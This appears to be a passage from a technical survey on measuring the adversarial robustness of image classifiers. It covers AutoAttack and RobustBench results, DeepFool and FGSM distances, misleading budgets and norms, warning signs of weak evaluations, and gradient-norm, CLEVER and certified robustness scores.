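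The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, that Croce and Hein measured on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues trained the first network with PGD, and Wong and colleagues trained the second with FGSM from a random start. The other four are defences by Ding and colleagues, Zhang and Xu, Atzmon and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for the first four networks and 0.031, almost the same, for the last two.

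| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | First reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Wong | 83.34 | 45.90 | 43.22 | 43.74 | 53.32 | 43.21 | 46.06 |
| Ding | 84.36 | 50.12 | 41.74 | 42.47 | 55.53 | 41.44 | 47.18 |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.25 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 | 68.7 |
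| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

On the first two networks, the three gradient-based attacks agree within three points, and the combined result is about three points below PGD's original figure. Wong and colleagues' network is no harder to measure than the PGD-trained one, so single-step training does not by itself make PGD unreliable, provided the network has not collapsed.

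The other rows show why one attack is not enough. The cross-entropy attack overestimates the robustness of Zhang and Xu's network by 35 points and barely affects Atzmon's. The DLR attack breaks both. FAB does slightly better than DLR on Atzmon's network but has no effect on Xiao's, where only Square comes close to the combined result. The combined figure is lower than any single attack's because different attacks succeed on different images.

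Targeting each class in turn can also lower the measured accuracy. Wong and colleagues' network had 46.64% accuracy under an untargeted DLR attack with five restarts and 43.22% under the targeted version.

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks. For 48 of them, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases. The exception was Qin and colleagues' network with a linearity penalty, for which AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher. Qin and colleagues had used a variant of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, so a careful evaluator can match AutoAttack, but only with much more computation.

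On MNIST, however, Square Attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network to 88.56%, while the best gradient-based attack reduced it only to 90.57%. For Wong and colleagues' FGSM-trained network, the figures were 83.07% and 86.34%. Gradient-based attacks can therefore overestimate robustness on this dataset even after multi-step training, so an evaluation should include an attack that does not use gradients.

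### RobustBench and the limits of a standard suite

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack at fixed budgets. For l-infinity perturbations, the budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. To be listed, a defence needs a public paper, and its developers have to share the trained network so that the organisers can run the evaluation. The organisers accept entries without a network provisionally and mark them as unverified.

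Croce and colleagues also exclude three kinds of classifier because no standard attack tests them reliably. The first has zero gradients almost everywhere, for example because it rounds its inputs. The second uses randomness when predicting, and the third solves an optimisation problem for each prediction. Randomness causes large errors in measured robustness. One adversarially trained defence with a random component had a reported accuracy of 52.8%, but Croce and Hein reduced it to 26.3% with an attack that averaged 20 gradients at each point.

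A network can satisfy all these rules and still appear more robust than it is. Xiao and colleagues' network had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the 52.4% reported in its paper, and running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one reduced it to 7.40%. Croce and colleagues then added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. The warning depends on Square succeeding, so it can't detect adversarial examples that all four attacks miss.

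A more recent case is MeanSparse, an operator that developers add to a network after adversarial training to suppress small variations in its internal features. In April 2026, RobustBench listed a CIFAR-10 network with this operator at 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 73.71% for the same network without it. An attack that used a smoother approximation of the operator when computing gradients reduced the first figure to 73.10%, turning an apparent gain of 1.6 points into a loss of 0.6. The CIFAR-100 list showed the same pattern. The network with the operator scored 44.78% under AutoAttack but 42.25% under the adapted attack, compared with 42.67% for the original network. AutoAttack's overestimates were small, at two to three points, but large enough to reverse the ranking on both datasets.

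The network without the operator, by Bartoldson and colleagues, was first on the CIFAR-10 list. It has 93.68% clean accuracy and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first as of June 2026. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models on the same list, all published between 2018 and 2024. The leaderboard is therefore a good source of tested networks for comparison, but its top score may no longer be the best achieved.

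Researchers do not always run all of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* leaves out the FAB attack because it was ineffective against the networks tested, and uses a fixed quarter of the test images. Its accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than the leaderboard's. This difference is within the sampling error for 2,500 images, but it would matter in a comparison with a leaderboard entry of similar accuracy.

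### How DeepFool measures the smallest perturbation

DeepFool needs no budget, because it estimates how far each image is from the decision boundary. For a linear classifier with score f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest route to the boundary in Euclidean distance runs along w. The required perturbation is

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²,

and its length is |f(x)|/‖w‖. In the linear example with w = (2, −1, 1) and a score of 0.9, this gives r = (−0.3, 0.15, −0.15), with a length of 0.37.

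For a nonlinear classifier, DeepFool repeats this step until the label changes, replacing w each time with the gradient at the current point. In one dimension, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. Because the steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total perturbation by 1.02 to push the input across.

With several classes, DeepFool compares the predicted class with every rival k. It computes the differences between their scores, f′ₖ, and between the gradients of those scores, w′ₖ, then moves the input towards the rival with the smallest |f′ₖ|/‖w′ₖ‖. For l-infinity perturbations, the divisor is the l1 norm of w′ₖ, and each pixel changes by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its entry in w′ₖ. As with any attack, the size of the perturbation it finds is only an upper bound on the size of the smallest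 perturbation that changes the prediction.

In the one-dimensional example, DeepFool can overestimate the smallest adversarial perturbation by about ten times. The margin at the clean input is 1 and its slope is +10, so the first step goes left to −0.1. If the outer slopes continue beyond the budget, the margin there is 1.47 and the slope is −5. The second step goes right by 1.47/5 = 0.294 and lands at 0.194, where the label is wrong, so DeepFool stops. It returns a distance of 0.194, before the final 2% increase, but the true distance is 0.019. An evaluator who used this result to judge robustness at a budget of 0.03 would wrongly call the input safe.

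A binary search along the line between the clean input and DeepFool's result would correct this error. The label changes only once between 0 and 0.194, so repeatedly halving the interval would converge to 0.019. In an image with thousands of pixels, the same search can shorten a perturbation but can't improve a poor direction.

### Distances from FGSM and DeepFool

To compare networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide the length of each perturbation by the length of the image and average over the test set:

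ρ = (1/N) · Σ ‖r(x)‖ / ‖x‖,

where N is the number of test images. A value of 0.02 means that the average perturbation has 2% of the Euclidean norm of its image. They computed ρ with DeepFool and with FGSM for six networks with standard training. The last column compares the two methods again using l-infinity distances, which they measured only for the smaller networks.

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | FGSM divided by DeepFool | Same ratio, l-infinity |
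|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | 13 | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | 25 | – |

Even if DeepFool's distances are exact, FGSM overestimates the distance to the boundary by a factor of about five on the small networks and up to 25 on ImageNet. Part of this gap comes from how the methods were compared. FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, which is an inefficient way to keep the Euclidean norm small. In the l-infinity norm, the ratio drops to between two and three. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used one value of ε for the whole test set, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of images. Most images need a smaller ε, so choosing one for each image would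 lower FGSM's average distance.

The choice of method also affects how networks rank in robustness. CaffeNet is more robust than GoogLeNet when measured with DeepFool, but less robust when measured with FGSM. So FGSM distances could rank networks wrongly even before adversarial training made the gradients less reliable.

### Fine-tuning on FGSM and DeepFool examples

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues next tested whether training on adversarial examples could make the four smaller networks more robust. They trained three copies of each network for five more epochs at half the previous learning rate. One copy trained only on DeepFool examples, another only on FGSM examples, and a third on clean images for comparison. They measured ρ with DeepFool after each epoch.

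Fine-tuning on DeepFool examples raised ρ by about 50% on the MNIST networks and 40% on NIN, and much of the benefit appeared after a single epoch. Fine-tuning on FGSM examples reduced robustness on MNIST and increased the test error on clean images in all four networks, for example from 1.0% to 4.4% for LeNet on MNIST and from 11.5% to 21.2% for NIN. With DeepFool examples, these two errors fell slightly, to 0.8% and 11.2%.

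Because DeepFool was used for both training and testing, the gains from DeepFool training could reflect a network that had learned to weaken that attack. The later curvature experiments make this unlikely, since fine-tuning on DeepFool examples also greatly raised accuracy under PGD. The decline after FGSM training is harder to dismiss as a measurement error, because masked gradients usually make an attack return longer perturbations and so would have hidden a loss of robustness.

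Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the FGSM perturbations were too large and sometimes changed the digit itself. To test this, they fine-tuned a network on DeepFool perturbations at one, two and three times their normal length. Longer perturbations led to lower robustness, as predicted.

Perturbation size is probably not the whole explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.25 on MNIST, and the error on clean images fell. FGSM needed a similar ε, about 0.26, to fool LeNet on 90% of images. If the fine-tuning used that value, the more important difference may be that Goodfellow and colleagues kept clean images in the loss, whereas the fine-tuning used only perturbed ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also point out that the two training objectives differed.

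They then fine-tuned NIN on FGSM examples again, at one-tenth of the original learning rate, and used both methods to track its robustness relative to the starting network. DeepFool showed a loss of robustness after the first epoch. The FGSM estimates showed steady improvement instead, which exaggerated the benefit of the training.

### Measuring distances after multi-step training

Multi-step adversarial training halved the number of steps DeepFool typically needed on a ResNet-50, and the more linear loss should also make the distances DeepFool finds more accurate. Rahmati and colleagues followed DeepFool's path on a single image and found that it stayed close to the straight line from the image to the final adversarial example on the adversarially trained network, but strayed much further on the ordinary one. A smallest-perturbation attack with a low step limit may therefore work well on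 the adversarially trained network but stop too early on the ordinary one.

This makes ratios of distances hard to interpret. Rahmati and colleagues define robustness gain as the perturbation length for the adversarially trained network divided by the length for the ordinary one. The gain was about 17 with DeepFool. It was smaller with attacks that use only the predicted label, and rose as those attacks were allowed more queries. They conclude that adversarial training helps less against attackers with little information.

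That conclusion is right for those attackers, but the smaller ratio does not mean the boundary has moved less. An attack can overestimate either distance, so the ratio can be too high or too low. If a weak attack overestimates the distance by a factor of six on the ordinary network and two on the adversarially trained one, a true 17-fold gain will be measured as less than sixfold. An evaluator should report both distances as well as their ratio.

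### Why one budget or one norm can mislead

When two classifiers' robustness curves cross, which classifier is more robust depends on the perturbation budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove that comparing classifiers at selected budgets can be arbitrarily misleading. For any two separate sets of budgets, they can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second.

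They found the same problem in small CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows percentage accuracy under PGD. The robust-loss method trains on a provable upper bound on the adversarial loss. MMR pushes the decision boundary away from the training images, either together with adversarial training or for several norms at once.

| Budget | Standard | Adversarial training | Robust loss | MMR with adversarial training | MMR for several norms |
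|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 40 | 62 | 57 | 58 | 46 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 32 | 43 | 37 | 26 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 8 | 27 | 16 | 9 |

Adversarial training is the best method at a perturbation budget of 1/255 and the worst of the four defences at 8/255. Researchers use both budgets on CIFAR-10, so a paper could support either conclusion with a conventional choice of budget. Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one budget.

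A curve can also show that training was too specific to one budget. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the curves for networks trained with MMR and adversarial training change slope near the training budget. Risse and colleagues suggest that training may have moved the boundary just beyond that distance for many images. Testing at exactly the training budget would then give an unusually favourable result.

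The same problem affects comparisons between training methods. Lin trained CIFAR-100 networks at several perturbation budgets and tested them with AutoAttack. At 8/255, single-step training with N-FGSM reached 22.68% accuracy, compared with 23.78% for training with ten PGD steps. At 32/255, N-FGSM had 0.00% accuracy and PGD training had 4.13%. A comparison at 8/255 alone would make N-FGSM look like a nearly equal substitute for PGD training.

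Changing the norm can reverse a robustness ranking, even for linear classifiers. Suppose the earlier classifier, with weights (2, −1, 1), and a second one, with weights (3, 0, 0), both give an input a margin of 0.9. The l-infinity distances are 0.9/4 = 0.225 and 0.9/3 = 0.3, so the second classifier is more robust at this input. The Euclidean distances are 0.37 and 0.3, so the first is more robust. The first classifier spreads its weight over three features, which makes it more sensitive to small changes in all of them at once. Risse and colleagues saw such a reversal between two CIFAR-10 networks at common budgets, 2/255 in the l-infinity norm and 0.1 in the Euclidean norm.

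An evaluator should therefore plot the curve from zero to well beyond the training budget, and use a second norm if an attacker could make other kinds of changes. The curve's reliability depends on the attack used to produce it. If the attack weakens as ε grows, the curve will be too flat and may cross another network's curve at the wrong place.

### Warning signs of a weak evaluation

Some results are impossible, or at least very unlikely, if the attack is working properly. An evaluator can check for most of them without knowing how the defence works.

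| Result | Why it is suspicious | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| PGD does less damage than FGSM | PGD could have reached the FGSM perturbation | Longer steps, random starts |
| Accuracy exceeds clean accuracy or rises with ε | The clean image and all smaller perturbations remain available | A different attack, keeping the worst result for each image |
| A transfer attack or Square beats the direct gradient attack | The direct attack has more information | More restarts, an attack adapted to the defence |
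| Steps of 2ε beat moderate steps | The gradient near the image is probably misleading | Auto-PGD, many random starts |
| Cross-entropy and DLR give very different results | The same adversarial examples exist for both | A count of zero gradients |
| Accuracy keeps falling as restarts increase | The search has not finished | More restarts until it levels off |
| Accuracy is above chance when ε is half the pixel range | The attack could turn every image into the same grey square | Checks for errors in the attack code |

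In the last test, a deterministic classifier gives the grey square a single label, so with ten equally common classes, its robust accuracy at that budget is at most 10%. An attack that leaves accuracy at 40% has therefore failed to find adversarial examples that exist, whatever the defence.

Two of these signs appear in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, in which Rajhans and Khawarey test classifiers for phishing and network intrusion. Their robustness index is the average accuracy over ε from 0 to 0.3. For the phishing classifier with standard training, the index is 0.62 under FGSM and 0.76 under PGD. At ε = 0.3, accuracy falls from 0.91 on clean data to 0.30 under FGSM, but only to about 0.72 under PGD.

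Rajhans and Khawarey attribute this to the projection step and the scaling of the features, which they think make PGD's perturbations more conservative. A simpler explanation is the size and number of PGD's steps. PGD takes ten steps of 0.01 at every budget, and the paper mentions no random start, so the attack can change a feature by at most 0.1, while FGSM changes it by up to 0.3. For any ε above 0.1, the projection has no effect and PGD produces the same perturbation as at 0.1.

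The reported index fits this explanation. If accuracy under PGD falls linearly from 0.91 to 0.72 as ε rises to 0.1, then stays at 0.72 because the attack can go no further, the average is (0.1 × 0.815 + 0.2 × 0.72)/0.3 = 0.75, almost exactly the reported value. The higher index under PGD is therefore not evidence of gradient masking, or of robustness to multi-step attacks at budgets above 0.1.

The second warning sign is that, after adversarial training, the network-intrusion classifier has a clean accuracy of 0.73 but an index of 0.78 under FGSM and 0.92 under PGD. Short steps can't explain this, because an attack that barely changes the inputs would leave the index at about 0.73. Either the perturbations corrected many of the classifier's mistakes, or the figures contain an error.

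Label leaking could produce such corrections, because both the training and test perturbations used the true labels. A reporting error is also possible, since the paper gives the PGD index of the standard phishing classifier as 0.76 in one place and 0.72 in another. Until someone resolves this, the higher PGD index after adversarial training is weak evidence that the classifiers became more robust. Rerunning PGD with ten steps of ε/4 would let the attack cross the whole budget at every ε, with the same amount of computation per start. Several random starts and a comparison with perturbations from the standard classifier would help show how much of the improvement is real.

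## Scores computed without an attack

An evaluator who runs an attack can't tell how many adversarial examples the attack missed. Several metrics avoid this problem by not searching for adversarial examples. Most of them estimate robustness from how steeply a classifier's scores change near an image. These estimates still depend on gradients, which single-step training can make misleading.

### The gradient at the input

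The simplest estimate treats the classifier as linear. If m(x) is the output margin, then for a small perturbation δ

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + δ·∇m(x).

Among perturbations with ‖δ‖ₚ = r, the last term can fall as low as −r‖∇m(x)‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. This q-norm is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. The approximate margin therefore reaches zero at

r = m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖_q.

This rule gave the exact distance for the linear classifier. In the one-dimensional example, it gives 0.1 instead of 0.019. It also gives 0.1 for the altered version, which is robust throughout the budget, so the estimate can't be used to rank the two by robustness.

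Many evaluators report only the norm of the loss gradient. The gradient nearly vanishes when the classifier is confident, whether or not it is robust, a further problem that also weakens cross-entropy attacks. In the earlier linear example, the loss gradient has an l1 norm of 1.16. Multiplying all the weights by ten reduces the norm to 0.005 but leaves the distance to the boundary at 0.225. Dividing the margin by the norm of its own gradient avoids this problem.

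The same thing seems to happen in real networks. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba measured the l1 norm of the loss gradient on 10,000 ImageNet images. A ResNet-50 with standard training had 0.25% accuracy under ten-step PGD. The average norm was 0.030 on the few images it still classified correctly and 3,021 on the others. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to zero, so even those few images were not robust. Their small gradients were a sign that PGD had no direction to follow.

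Averages over many images are more useful. The table shows the results for three architectures. Swin-B and Swin-L are transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches.

| Network | Average norm, standard training | Average norm, adversarial training | AutoAttack accuracy after adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3,013 | 57 | 34.96 |
| Swin-B | 3,892 | 37 | 56.16 |
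| Swin-L | 2,408 | 34 | 59.56 |

Adversarial training reduced the norm by a factor of 50 to 100, and the adversarially trained network with the smallest norm was the most robust. The norms of the three networks with standard training differed by more than 1,000, but all three had zero AutoAttack accuracy. A norm much lower than a standard network's is therefore encouraging, but a modest difference may not reflect any difference in robustness.

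### Training for a small gradient

A harder test of a metric is to train networks to score well on it and see whether they become robust. If the loss is linear throughout the budget, its worst value there is L + ε‖∇L‖₁. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a weighted form of this expression as a training objective:

0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇L‖₁,

with ε = 4/255. The constant σ = 0.225 adjusts for the scale on which the network receives its pixels. Training uses only natural images. Unlike FGSM training, it also accounts for how each parameter update changes the input gradient.

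The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a Swin-B trained this way and of one trained on three-step PGD examples. Where a budget is given, accuracy is measured under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-norm penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| PGD | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

Training with the penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of PGD training at 4/255 and took about 63% as long per batch. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. Under 100-step PGD, the two networks' accuracies differed by less than ten points at every budget up to 32/255.

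This result depends on smooth activation functions. ReLU, the most common activation, outputs zero for negative inputs and copies positive ones, so its slope jumps at zero. GELU is similar, but its slope changes smoothly. With GELUs, a ResNet-50 reached 30.00% under AutoAttack with the penalty and 32.64% with PGD training. With ReLUs, the figures were 6.82% and 31.60%. The ReLU network trained with the penalty also had only 16.94% clean accuracy, so it had failed to learn the task. Its low score therefore reflects a limit of the training method and is weak evidence about the gradient norm as a metric. The result also required an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate, and the Swin networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

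A network with a small gradient at each image could still be fragile a short distance away, as the one-dimensional example shows. Training did not produce that outcome here, presumably because a smooth network can't easily change slope so abruptly. But the gradient norm doesn't account for all of the robustness. On the five example images in the paper, the two Swin-B networks have almost the same gradient norms, though one is 4.5 points more robust at 4/255. The gap is only 0.4 points at 1/255, which is what one would expect if the gradient at the image becomes less informative further away. (PGD training at a smaller budget might have widened that gap.)

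The direction of the gradient matters too. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another Swin-B to align its gradients with the edges in each image, without penalising their size. The model reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack.

### CLEVER and the steepest gradient nearby

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replaced the gradient at the image with the steepest gradient in the area around it. Their score, CLEVER, estimates a distance within which no adversarial example exists.

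Let c be the predicted class, j a rival, and g(x) the score of c minus the score of j. Let L be the largest value of ‖∇g‖_q anywhere in a ball of radius R around the image. This is the local Lipschitz constant of g, the fastest rate at which g can change inside the ball. For any perturbation within the ball,

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L‖δ‖ₚ,

so the prediction can't change to j as long as ‖δ‖ₚ is less than g(x)/L. The lower bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation is therefore

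β = min( g(x)/L, R ),

and for an attack that may aim at any class, the smallest such value over all rivals. The cap at R is necessary because the scores may change faster outside the ball, as *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the documentation of a software library that includes CLEVER, explains. A score equal to R means only that the estimated distance is at least R.

In the one-dimensional example, the steepest slope within the budget is 60, which gives β = 1/60 = 0.017, just below the true distance of 0.019. In the robust version, the steepest slope is 10, and 1/10 exceeds the budget, so β is capped at 0.03. The Lipschitz bound thus distinguishes two classifiers that have the same gradient at the input.

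The difficulty is finding L, because nobody can check the gradient at every point in the ball. CLEVER samples instead:

1. It draws 1,024 random points from the ball, computes ‖∇g‖_q at each and keeps the largest value.
2. It repeats this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
3. It fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima and uses the distribution's upper end-point as the estimate of L.

The third step comes from extreme value theory. If the maxima of larger and larger samples settle into a stable distribution after rescaling, it must belong to one of three families. Of these, only the reverse Weibull has a highest possible value. Its cumulative distribution is

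G(y) = exp( −((a − y)/b)ᶜ ) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a,

where b and c set its scale and shape (this c is not the class), and a is the end-point. The fit can thus give an estimate above the largest gradient in the sample. One score takes 512,000 gradients for each image and rival class, far more than most attacks.

### What the original tests covered

Weng and colleagues tested 11 networks: four on MNIST, four on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. None was adversarially trained, but four of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks used other defences. Some used defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the class probabilities from an earlier network, and others used a bounded ReLU, which caps each unit's output.

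They compared CLEVER with the distances found by two attacks. One is Carlini and Wagner's (CW), which searches for a small perturbation, and the other is an iterative version of FGSM. The table shows averages for the convolutional networks when the attacker may aim at any class.

| Network | CW, Euclidean | CLEVER, Euclidean | Iterative FGSM, l-infinity | CLEVER, l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
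| MNIST, no defence | 1.500 | 0.721 | 0.288 | 0.057 |
| MNIST, distillation | 1.548 | 0.865 | 0.283 | 0.063 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 1.337 | 0.833 | 0.285 | 0.065 |
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 0.195 | 0.072 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10, distillation | 0.285 | 0.130 | 0.024 | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10, bounded ReLU | 0.159 | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.001 |

The CLEVER score is below the attack's distance in every row, as a lower bound should be. On CIFAR-10, it ranks the three networks in the same order as the attacks do. But on MNIST, in Euclidean distance, the bounded-ReLU network has a higher CLEVER score than the undefended one, even though CW finds shorter perturbations for the bounded-ReLU network.

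The disagreement was larger when the attacks had to reach the least likely class. For the bounded-ReLU network on MNIST, CLEVER's supposed lower bound averaged 3.312 in Euclidean distance, 41% above the average distance of 2.349 at which CW had found adversarial examples. For the undefended network, the averages were 1.257 for CLEVER and 2.377 for CW, so the defence more than doubled the CLEVER score without increasing CW's average distance. A likely reason is that a bounded ReLU has zero slope once it reaches its limit, which would make the sampled gradients too small.

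CLEVER also exceeded CW's distance on individual images. This happened on 15% to 25% of images for Inception v3, depending on the target class, and on at most 4% for the other two ImageNet networks.

Weng and colleagues checked the extreme-value fit with a statistical test, which rejected it for almost none of the images. This supports their choice of distribution for the gradients they sampled, but it doesn't show that the samples included the largest gradients in the ball.

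The sampling radius also affects the score. The radius used was R = 5. In a Euclidean ball of that radius around a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, half of all uniformly drawn points lie more than 4.99 from the centre. CW changed the undefended network's prediction at an average distance of 0.195. Nearly all the sampled gradients therefore came from points about 25 times as far from the image as the adversarial examples CW found.

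### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that an estimate of a lower bound is not itself a lower bound. His counterexample takes an ordinary, fragile network g and rounds its input first:

f(x) = g(h(x)), where h(x) = ceil(cx)/c.

The function h is a staircase with c steps per unit. With c = 255, it rounds each pixel to roughly the precision of an ordinary image file, so the network behaves almost as before. But the staircase is flat everywhere except at the jumps, and a random point almost never lands on one. All the sampled gradients are therefore zero, and CLEVER scores the network as perfectly robust.

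CLEVER's theory doesn't cover functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a narrow ramp. The function then has a finite Lipschitz constant, but samples can still miss the ramps. Suppose the ramps fill one millionth of the ball. The probability that 100,000 random points include at least one on a ramp is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%.

With CLEVER's 512,000 points, the chance that at least one lands on the ramp is about 40%. Even then the score wouldn't be useful, because such a narrow ramp is so steep that the estimate of L would become huge and the score would fall almost to zero. CLEVER would therefore report either no robustness or perfect robustness, depending on chance.

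Goodfellow also pointed out that computers round numbers, so a function that is smooth in theory may not be smooth in practice. If a unit saturates, its gradient can round to exactly zero. CLEVER does not detect this, so a good score can come from either a robust network or a failed estimate.

Goodfellow constructed this staircase function to make CLEVER fail. Some defences round their inputs, but adversarial training doesn't add rounding to a network. He proved that a high CLEVER score doesn't guarantee robustness, but he didn't establish how often the score is wrong for trained networks.

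### The reply, and what it answers

Weng, Zhang and colleagues gave three answers in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). First, CLEVER uses raw class scores, not the probabilities derived from them, so saturation in the final layer can't mask the gradient. Second, it samples gradients at many points around the image, so it should get past a misleading region close to the image. Third, an evaluator who knows that the network rounds its input can use a differentiable substitute for the rounding. The network still processes the rounded image, but the evaluator calculates the gradient as if rounding had left the image unchanged.

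The substitute was tested on a 121-layer DenseNet for ImageNet. The average score for the runner-up class was 0.142 without rounding and 0.102 with each colour channel rounded to three bits. With JPEG compression, which also blocks gradients, it was 0.115. The scores didn't rise, so the substitute prevented the inflation Goodfellow described.

This answers the staircase objection if the evaluator has access to the network and knows which layer to replace. It does not help when training causes the masking, because the misleading shape is then in the weights rather than in a layer that can be replaced. Using raw scores also leaves saturation inside the network, which may have inflated the result for bounded ReLUs.

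For adversarially trained networks, the argument about sampling matters most. It works in one dimension, where the steep part of the example fills 47% of the budget. In an image, random points can miss a region of the same shape. Suppose the same margin curve applies to a CIFAR-10 image, and that the position along it is the average of sᵢδᵢ over the 3,072 pixel values, where s is a fixed pattern of plus and minus signs. An attacker can still change the label at an l-infinity distance of 0.019 by moving every pixel according to s. But at a random point in the budget, most of the pixel changes cancel out. The position then has a standard deviation of

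0.03/√(3 × 3,072) = 0.0003.

The steep part begins at 0.002, more than six standard deviations away. All 512,000 samples would almost certainly fall on the small bump, where the gradient norm is 10. CLEVER would then return the capped value of 0.03, even though the image has an adversarial example at 0.019.

Doubling the sampling radius would solve the problem in this example, because about half of the batches would then include a steep point. On a real network, however, the evaluator doesn't know how wide the bump is, and can't simply choose a very large radius, because that would include steep regions far from the image and make the score too low.

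Real networks may be easier to sample than this example. Tramèr and colleagues found that, on an adversarially trained Inception v3, taking a single random step before the gradient step more than doubled the error rate, so gradients at random points near the images were more informative than those at the images. The gradient norm at the images had also risen after single-step training. If nearby gradients are equally large, CLEVER would correctly give such a network a low score.

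Weng and colleagues also proposed a second-order score, which uses the gradient at the image and the largest curvature found by sampling. Its formula has the same form as the curvature bound by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, with the margin in place of the required rise in loss. On a small CIFAR-10 network, it gave a higher average than the original score for one type of target class and a lower average for two. The second-order score requires smooth activations. In a ReLU network, the sampled curvature would be zero at almost every point, and the formula would reduce to the margin divided by the gradient norm at the image.

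### CLEVER on adversarially trained networks

Neither of these CLEVER papers tests an adversarially trained network. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) comes closer by estimating Lipschitz constants for MNIST networks after standard and PGD training. Every method gave lower values after PGD training. But a lower Lipschitz constant doesn't by itself mean a longer distance, because adversarial training also tends to shrink the margin. The paper also warns that CLEVER's estimates can be far from the true constant for high-dimensional inputs.

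Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, measured this error by computing the true constant for very small networks. For networks that tell handwritten 1s from 7s, CLEVER's estimate of L was 37% too low on average, which would make the score 1/0.63 ≈ 1.6 times the distance that the exact constant guarantees. Taking the largest of a random sample of gradients gave a value 42% too low, so the extreme-value fit seems to have reduced the error only slightly. On networks trained on artificial data, CLEVER's estimate was 28% too high, which makes the score too low, so an evaluator can't correct the error by assuming that it always has the same direction.

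Jordan and Dimakis also tracked the exact constant during training on artificial data. FGSM training kept it lower than any other method they compared, while a standard penalty on large weights made it higher than no penalty. So FGSM training can make a small network less sensitive to its input as well as harder to attack with FGSM. This doesn't rule out a collapse in a larger network, and it seems no one has tested whether CLEVER would detect one.

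### Certified bounds

Certified methods prove, without sampling, that L, or the change in the scores, can't exceed some value anywhere in the budget. The proof holds however the network was trained, even if the gradient at the image is misleading.

But the proven value may be far from the true one. For example, a network with one input might compute the score 10·max(0, x) − 9·max(0, x). The slope of this score is never more than 1, because the two terms nearly cancel. A method that bounds each term separately can prove only that the slope is at most 19. The distance it guarantees is then correct but 19 times shorter than the exact slope allows, which makes it a poor measure of the network's robustness.

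*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) describes two faster methods with tighter bounds. Fast-Lin bounds each ReLU between two straight lines and propagates these bounds through the network to the scores. Fast-Lip bounds the local Lipschitz constant. The paper compares both methods with Reluplex, an exact method, and notes that CLEVER is not a certified bound.

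Jordan and Dimakis measured how loose such bounds can be. The last two columns give the certified distance as a share of the distance the exact constant would certify.

| Method | Excess in L, 1s and 7s | Excess in L, artificial data | Distance, 1s and 7s | Distance, artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear relaxation of the exact method | 39% | 362% | 72% | 22% |
| Fast-Lip | 63% | 388% | 61% | 20% |
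| LipSDP | 114% | 39% | 47% | 72% |
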